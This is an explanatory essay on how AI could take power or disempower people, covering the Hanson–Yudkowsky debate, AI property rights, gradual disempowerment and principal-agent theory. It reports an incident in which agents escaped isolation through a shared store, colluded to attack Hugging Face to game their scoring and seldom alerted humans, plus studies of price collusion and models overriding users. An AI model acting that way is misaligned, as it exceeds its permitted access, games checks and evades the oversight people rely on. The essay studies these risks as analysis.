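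Somebody also has to be willing and able to use the advantage. Readers of KatjaGrace's post discussed whether the United States had a decisive advantage when only it had the atomic bomb. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have taken over the world, no small group inside it could easily have done so. Those who built the bomb needed pilots, soldiers and a government to use it.

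AI could weaken this last restraint. If a small group controlled the systems that ran a country's government, army and economy, it would depend much less on other people's cooperation. Davidson suggests that a group that seized power this way could also block the sales and exports that normally spread technology. The group might then turn a national lead of a few months into lasting control, even though the country as a whole would never have agreed to try.

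## Whether many competing AI systems would keep to human law

Even if Hanson is right that no AI project will ever outgrow the rest of the world, people would still share that world with many AIs, which together might be far more capable than humans. If one AI wanted to rob or kill people, the other AIs would protect them only if those AIs objected to the crime.

### Why selfish AIs might leave people's property alone

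Hanson thinks competing AIs would object to exterminating humans, out of self-interest. In "Wrapping Up", a December 2008 post, he argued that people cooperate on a large scale because fighting destroys the resources they are fighting over, and because institutions such as property rights enforce deals that benefit both sides. He expected AIs to need these institutions to keep the peace among themselves. Exterminating humans would put the institutions at risk, so even AIs that cared nothing for people would have a reason to leave them alone.

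The idea goes back to a 1994 essay that Hanson quotes in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. In the essay's example, short people could organise and kill all the tall people tonight. They don't because they know that blond people might be next and nobody could say where the killing would end, and because many of them have tall friends.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on LessWrong, explains how AI systems could keep to human law without any compassion for humans. Law is roughly a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit most of society's power, and each person they approach risks punishment for joining or even for keeping quiet. A successful robbery would also make the next one easier to organise, so many of the robbers would have to worry about being robbed later.

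A simple calculation shows how strong this deterrent might be. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what they already own. Suppose also that the robbery would weaken the law enough to add a probability q that any given AI later loses everything. An AI that wants the highest expected wealth gains from the robbery only if

q < h

If people own 1% of the world's wealth, a 2% risk of later ruin is enough to deter the AIs from taking it. If people own half, the risk has to be above 50%. People's property is therefore most tempting early in the transition, when they still own nearly everything, although AIs are also least able to take it then. The formula leaves out what the AIs would lose by fighting, which would deter them further and so helps Hanson's case, but nobody knows how large q, the risk of later ruin, would be.

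Hanson concludes that people should care more about AIs' respect for law than about their values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they depend on what they own and mainly need the locals to respect their property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson notes that most horses could not earn enough to live on after machines replaced them, and horses had no savings.

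One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* asked why developers who could make robots value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. Hanson's argument relies on the robots' own interests, so it is most useful if developers can't reliably instill either kind of value.

### Yudkowsky's fear of a shared takeoff

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than to argue that they won't collectively race ahead of humans. If AIs had no built-in concern for people, he thought, they could easily agree to write "statue-slow, defenseless" humans out of the system, and all the AIs would benefit. He therefore feared nonlocal takeoffs as well as local ones.

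He also doubted that selfishness holds the human economy together. He thought people keep most of their agreements partly from a sense of honour, which they need because nobody can watch everyone who might betray them. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code. Hanson replied that selfish creatures would have to spend somewhat more on policing one another, but not vastly more, and that large-scale cooperation depends on institutions anyway.

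Whether AIs would keep to human law depends a lot on how well they could verify one another's intentions. Hanson suggested that they might reveal parts of their minds to prove that they were honest or committed to a course of action. This undermines his argument, because the fear of being next deters AIs from robbing people only if they can't trust one another to stop at humans. If each could prove that it would stop, robbing people would set no threatening precedent, and q would be close to zero. Today's AIs can't prove this, because the code that runs a language model reveals little about its aims, and nobody can yet reliably read them from its billions of parameters. Better methods of reading those aims might also help people discover a plot.

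Hanson and Yudkowsky also made different assumptions about whether AIs would need human institutions. Replacing human courts and contracts would be hard while AIs traded mainly with people, but much easier once they traded mainly with one another. Hanson did not expect AIs to respect every human claim. In "Two Visions Of Heritage", he wrote that future societies would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients" (people who had survived from our time), but would probably enforce more limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. Even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty to live on.

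Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain how a poor majority of AIs would replace the old legal system. The question exposes a weakness in Hanson's position, because AIs that could cancel people's largest claims without endangering their own property might also be able to cancel the smaller ones. Hanson could answer that societies often limit property rights without abolishing them, as they do with taxes, but then AIs would decide how much people kept.

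Finally, the law might treat humans as a separate class. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clear line between humans and AIs would make it easier for AIs to coordinate, since each could guess whose side the others would take, and would make robbing humans look like a special case. That line is much clearer than the one between short and tall people. The essay suggests blurring it with many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, and with trade and friendship between the groups. It strongly advises against starting the two groups out with separate legal systems.

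### When stronger groups have respected property

The removal of the Cherokee is a harder test of Hanson's argument than his example of short and tall people. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The federal government forced most of the Cherokee to leave anyway, and settlers took over the land. Property rights among the settlers remained secure because American law treated Native Americans as a separate class whose losses set no precedent for anyone else.

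In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued that settlers tended to buy land from Native Americans when taking it by force would have been costly, and seized it more often once a standing army shifted much of the cost of fighting to taxpayers. On this account, Native Americans' ability to resist had protected their property more than settlers' respect for law had.

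Nazi Germany is an even clearer case of a state robbing one easily identified group without destroying property rights for everyone else. The state took the property of Jews, but the economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner found that other industrial firms generally remained in private hands and kept considerable freedom over what to produce and where to invest.

Some weaker groups have fared better. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast studied how medieval rulers treated foreign merchants, whom they could easily have robbed. A ruler could cheat one merchant with little risk, because others would still come to trade. Merchants were safer when a guild could organise a boycott by all of them. This supports Hanson's view that selfish rulers can respect property, but these rulers did so because they needed the trade. A boycott would not protect people from AIs that needed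 nothing from them.

Retired people are a weaker example for Hanson than they may seem, even though they own a great deal and younger people could easily overpower them. Retirees can vote and have younger relatives, and most young people expect to be old one day, whereas no AI expects to become human.

These cases suggest that a society can rob a minority without losing its legal order if the minority is easy to identify and has little power to retaliate. They are strong evidence against relying on the fear of setting a precedent alone to prevent such robbery, though they don't show that it is inevitable.

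### Giving AIs something to lose

Several writers want to strengthen the incentives for peace by giving AIs legal rights. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to a costly conflict. They think protecting AIs from needless harm would change little, and would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides could profit from many small trades over a long period.

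Guive adds in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI with savings and trading partners would risk losing them in a revolution, while an AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money to buy them.

The proposal works best while people still have something to sell. If an AI could produce much more than a person from the land and energy that person needs to live, trade alone would no longer give it a reason to stay peaceful. Property rights would also help AIs accumulate wealth, and with it the power to change the law. *Consider granting AIs freedom* supports the idea but concedes that the idea appears risky and would probably be very unpopular at first.

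Hanson also wanted the law to put pressure on developers. He compared AIs to pit bulls, whose owners should have to show they could pay for any injuries. Developers might have to buy insurance, and their insurers would insist on testing. This could prevent many ordinary accidents, but it would protect poorly against a takeover, because no insurer could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to order payment.

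### A million copies of one model

In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson said that if there were a million similarly capable AIs, the others would limit what any one of them could do. This works if their aims differ. But a company can run a million copies of one model, and every copy will have any flaw that came from the model's training.

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would make it help rob people. If everybody uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that nearly all AIs have the flaw. If the world divides its use equally among five models whose flaws are independent, the chance that most AIs have the flaw falls below 1%. With thousands of independent models, the chance would be practically zero. Today a few companies' models serve most users, which is closer to the case of five models than of thousands.

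Even five models from different companies might not be independent, because developers use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to like owls too, although nothing in the sequences referred to them. This happened only when both had started from the same base model. Some flaws may therefore spread easily between models that share a base model, even if nobody can see them in the training data.

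However, two companies can give copies of the same model opposite instructions, as when one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller. AI systems with separate interests may still cooperate against a third party. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, at the customers' expense, although nobody had told them to collude.

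### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence of large-scale cooperation among AI agents comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking tasks, many of which could not be completed in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

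The agents mainly wanted to cheat on the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scoring worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group.

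The agents quickly developed some simple institutions. They assigned work, reserved shared resources and let one another veto risky actions. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. The system often worked badly. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, and another trusted a signature without checking it.

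These rules are modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view that AIs could organise themselves without human institutions. But the agents' problem was unusually easy, because about 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model, most had the same goal, and they had no property to divide. Their signatures could prove who had sent a message but not what the sender intended. They also depended entirely on OpenAI's computers, and activity on the board fell sharply when many of their runs ended.

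The incident is more worrying as evidence about how reliably copies check one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Many recognised that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but few held back because of this. One that did refuse called the activity malicious. A search of the agents' records found between three and six agents that had considered alerting humans, and none that had done so. AIs therefore seem poor at policing one another in a group made up almost entirely of one model.

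Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This doesn't fit Hanson's picture of selfish agents who fear losing their own property enough to be deterred. An agent willing to sacrifice itself for its copies might not care about that threat. However, many of these volunteers thought they had already failed or had little of their computing budget left, so they were giving up less than it might seem.

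None of this shows that the agents had lasting aims of their own. Their shared goal came from the test they were given, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive humans rather than automated checks. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

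The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the attackers, to analyse the records. They found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation objected that this method would fail completely if AIs really were conspiring.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and wants independent researchers to study the motives behind the most serious ones. The most direct test of motive in the July attack would be to give the main model different tasks and see whether it still organised against outsiders. Wijk and colleagues could not run that test because OpenAI had deactivated the model and blocked access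 to it, even for its own researchers.

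## How people could lose control without any single takeover

People could lose control of their future even if every AI obeyed the law and no project pulled far ahead. Companies, governments and individuals would hand more and more decisions to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply. Each choice might be sensible for whoever made it, but together they might leave people unable to steer the world.

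Christiano, who expects AI progress to be smooth, gave an influential account of how people could lose control without a single takeover in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can try many messages on a voter, Bob, and keep the ones that make him more likely to vote for Alice. No such trial can show whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it works by trying a huge number of things and keeping whatever scores well.

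Christiano expects the scores to drift away from what people care about. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was changing the world. People would correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer at first.

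The second half of Christiano's account does involve AIs that break the rules. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and they would do well in tests because that would gain them influence. They might follow the rules until a war or a cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail at once. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, so this half is more speculative than the first.

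He thinks delegation on this scale would also be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared it to hiring 100 billion employees. By then, AIs would be doing almost everything in the world, and they wouldn't want people to undo the change.

### Production that nobody steers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition is central to the problem. A RAAP is a process that keeps going no matter who carries out each step. One harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

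In Critch's main story, software firms sell a tool that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and their remaining workers leave with generous payments. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that these firms have harmed consumers. Countries with loose regulations boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. By the time people agree that the firms' aims are a threat, they depend on the factories too much to shut them down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

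Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of losing track of the money. The ending doesn't change, because competition rewards whoever automates the next step. He describes a similar trap between two countries that each threaten to retaliate automatically against an attack. A false alarm could kill everyone, and putting people in charge of the final decision wouldn't help if the system gave them false information.

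One reader asked why a firm whose AI really served its shareholders couldn't be as automated and efficient as the others. Such a firm would have no reason to destroy the air its shareholders breathe. The firms in Critch's story destroy it partly because training has given their software opaque aims that nobody chose, so the story depends on badly aligned AI as well as competition. With well-aligned AI, competition would mostly threaten people who owned no shares, or harm everyone through pollution that no single firm had a reason to stop.

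### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the argument in the most detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

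The argument begins with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Businesses serve people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work, they lose their wages. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may also lose to one that doesn't. Meanwhile, people have less reason to learn skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary.

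Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This check on harmful beliefs weakens if AIs write, recommend and read much of what circulates. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives an early example, Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave like it. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

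Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate their citizens and extend the vote. Governments funded by oil revenue, known as rentier states, have less need to listen to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might resemble them. It might also lose a restraint on its power if it replaced human soldiers with automated forces, which might obey any order. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

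One institution can't easily repair another, because each fix tends to move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people get their spending power back, but they then rely on the state for that income while the state no longer depends on them.

### A household without wages

A hypothetical household earns $90,000 a year from work and $10,000 from assets. AI then takes over all work and makes national output ten times as large. Income from capital rises from 40% of output to all of it, so it grows 25-fold. A household that kept its share of the country's capital would receive $250,000 a year from its assets. But a household that has just lost its wages can't finance many of the new robots and data centres. In this example, its share of capital therefore falls by four fifths, and the government pays it $150,000.

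| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | $90,000 | $0 |
| Income from assets | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Payments from the government | $0 | $150,000 |
| Total income | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of national income, with the starting share as 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Votes | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The household is twice as rich but has lost most of its influence. It can no longer strike or take its skills to another employer. The government once gained from taxing the household but would now save $150,000 a year by abandoning it. Sellers have less reason to care what the household wants, because its share of total spending has fallen. If land prices rise tenfold along with output, the household can afford only a fifth as much land as before.

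The household's shares give it a little influence over companies, but three quarters of its income now depends on politics. If the government stopped paying, the household would have half its old income in a much more expensive country. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

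Economic theory supports the prediction that people would lose their wages if machines could do everything. When an AI can do a year's bookkeeping for $500, an employer who cares only about cost won't pay a person more than that. But wages may rise first, which could mislead people about where they are heading. In one scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for some time because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. In another, there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, and wages can keep rising. People would also keep some jobs because customers wanted a human, as they might for live music or childcare.

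Owning capital protects people better than working does, but perhaps not forever. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson notes that investments have historically earned more than the rate of economic growth. A fund that reinvested everything would own a growing share of the economy, and the law stops people from setting up such funds in their wills. Suppose that capital earns 30% a year while the economy grows by 25%. A family that spends a third of its return would lose half its share of the economy in about 17 years, while a fund that spends nothing would double its share in about 18.

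Hanson is more hopeful. In his 2023 essay, he argued that AIs would also earn very little because it is easy to make more of them, so people who owned other assets could still do well even if AIs freed themselves from their owners. But this offers little comfort to people who own no assets.

### Owners, voters and customers

The simplest reply to the disempowerment argument is that owners would still tell their AIs what to do. An owner who lacks the time or knowledge to run a company can have one AI manage it and another check the accounts. This reply depends almost entirely on developers being able to make AIs reliably loyal. Ownership also protects people only in proportion to what they own, so the reply addresses the worry that AIs will take control better than the worry that a few people will.

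Voters could redistribute the gains, and they could easily afford to. If output per household also started at $100,000 in the example, paying every household $150,000 would take only 15% of the new output. It is less clear that governments would keep paying people they no longer needed.

The record of oil states is less discouraging than *Gradual Disempowerment* implies. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make governments more authoritarian. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has yet had a government that needs none of these things. The best time to secure people's claims is therefore while they can still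 withhold their labour.

Others point out that firms need customers, but those customers can be other firms. An economy could keep growing by building power stations for data centres that design better power stations. The owners of these assets would shape demand much more than people living on transfers would.

Some critics doubt these gradual scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. Wars, recessions or a political backlash could interrupt it, particularly if millions of people lost their jobs while they could still vote and strike. A reader commenting on *Why you don't believe in Xhosa prophecies* complained that writing on disempowerment is too abstract, and that the concrete mechanisms are either unconvincing or already well known.

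The complaint is fair about the final steps. Falling wages and growing dependence on the state follow from fairly ordinary economics, but people would die out only if they also lost their property or political protection.

### Whether smarter agents serve people worse

Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists had studied delegation for decades and found nothing so alarming. Economists call whoever carries out a delegated task the agent. An agent whose work is hard to observe can often earn more than it would take to make the job worthwhile, and the excess is called an agency rent. Hanson expected rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that people and AIs would both gain. He knew of many things that make delegation harder, such as noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence wasn't one of them.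 Most economic models already assume that agents reason perfectly.

A simple textbook model shows what he means. An agent who makes an effort, at a cost of c, succeeds with probability p, and one who makes no effort appears to succeed with probability q. The principal sees only the apparent result and can't fine the agent for failing. To make effort worthwhile, the principal has to pay a bonus of at least c/(p − q) for success, which gives the agent an average rent of

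cq/(p − q)

If effort costs $10, p is 90% and q is 50%, the rent is $12.50. Intelligence isn't in the formula, but it may change q. A cleverer agent might be better at making bad work look good, and if that raised q to 80%, the rent would be $80. Normally, the principal can refuse to pay that much and do the job itself. Christiano fears that people will be unable to tell when an agent is faking, or will depend on it too much to refuse.

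Hanson also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. He doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of real child rulers whose guardians had overthrown them. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483, and his uncle and protector took the throne within three months. Such cases show that a weak principal needs institutions strong enough to restrain the agent, but they don't show that a less capable uncle would have been safer.

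Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* (2020). Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually large rents, because AIs could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them and later use them to shape the future. Models of a single job don't cover this. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Most models assume that somebody can enforce the contract and that the principal knows everything the agent might do. Hanson replied that real employers often don't know what their agents might do, and that anyone who thinks this matters more for AI should build a model that shows it.

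Researchers have begun to apply principal-agent theory to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it to a supervising AI that assigns tasks to other AIs, which may have their own aims and know things the supervisor doesn't. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the theory together with the law of agency, and warns that monitoring and penalties may work poorly on agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. A reader of Hanson's post described a small 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their users' aims in an online shopping task. GPT-4 followed its earlier training more rigidly, a result that doesn't clearly support either side.

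Hanson seems right that intelligence alone doesn't ruin delegation. He has pointed out that any large company is already a "superintelligence of sorts" and serves people reasonably well. But companies consist of people and operate under laws that other people enforce. The comparison gets weaker as AIs take over the jobs of employees, auditors and police.

### Values that change between generations

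Some second-hand accounts put Hanson's estimate of the risk to human survival at 1%, and others put it as high as 50%. His own statements are easier to reconcile, because the figure below 1% that he gave Hanania covers only Yudkowsky's scenario. In the same conversation, he predicts that "relatively soon we're just going to be replaced with artificial descendants". He expects factories to make these descendants from explicit designs and competition to select their values, which probably won't be ours.

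He sees this as a continuation of history. Farmers came to value different things from hunter-gatherers, and our values differ from both. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* describes DNA as a way of encoding descendants that was never going to last. One reader replied that biologists use "descendants" to mean biological offspring. Another thought people care about particular human beings and shared human traits, not about descendants as such.

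Many of the largest changes in the past happened without anyone choosing them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming, which spread because groups that adopted it outcompeted others. This supports Hanson's view that people have never had much control over the long run, so AI can't take much control away from them.

But past changes happened within limits that AI may remove. Every generation so far has had much the same biology, which has probably kept some values, such as love for children, from changing very far. Hanson has replied that early AIs will work near humans or in jobs humans used to do, which should keep them fairly similar to us. Language models offer some support for this, since they learn from human writing. The speed of change may matter as much as its extent, because if AI packed centuries of change into a few decades, people would live to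 see a world whose values they found repugnant.

One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* would postpone major changes in values until people understand them better. The future may last a billion years, so spending much more than ten years on the question would be worthwhile. But a pause risks becoming permanent. An essay from Forethought argues that a future built on something close to today's values would probably miss almost all of its potential value, and is sympathetic to eventually handing control to AIs.

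### What safety work has to cover

If change comes from competition among many systems, fixing the values of one system won't stop it. Suppose systems that protect human interests own 99% of AI-run wealth and grow it by 20% a year, while systems that ignore those interests own the other 1% and grow it by 30%. The second group will own more than half after about 57 years. This happens only if protecting people slows growth, so safety research that reduces this slowdown can help even in a competitive world.

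Hanson thinks that stopping the drift altogether would take strong global governance. Assadi adds that close cooperation among many states or a strong advantage for defenders could also, in principle, stop competitive pressure. If defence is easy enough, a community can grow slowly and keep its values without being conquered. Assadi finds it difficult to see how, without at least one of these three conditions, people could avoid a future that almost nobody would have chosen.

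Critch wants both to give individual AIs strong preferences against pushing people aside and to reduce the competitive pressure on whoever uses them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major business decisions AIs make and how much of popular culture people still create. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Governments have started to study smaller versions of the problem. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) covers failures caused by how agents interact separately from failures in how people govern the agents.

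Hanson advised against doing much of this work early. He compared it to someone in 1500 planning how to manage tanks and nuclear weapons, and recommended saving resources until a dangerous system appeared in a more concrete form. His advice made more sense in 2019 than it does now, because researchers can already study large groups of agents that organise themselves, like those that attacked Hugging Face. It still applies to more distant questions, such as what rights AIs should have in an economy without human workers.

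Giving more independent developers access to powerful AI makes it less likely that most AIs will share one flaw, but more likely that at least one developer will do something terrible. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is about 0.5% with five developers and 63% with a thousand. With a thousand developers, defenders would also have better tools, which might prevent many of these disasters. But some attacks, such as releasing an engineered virus, may be much easier to carry out than to stop.

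Giving only a few companies or governments access to a model reduces this danger but increases the risk that one of them will abuse its power. Developers can partly avoid this tradeoff by letting everyone use the model for ordinary work while limiting its most dangerous abilities to vetted users. A few companies would still decide whom to trust, so outsiders need a way to inspect and challenge their decisions.
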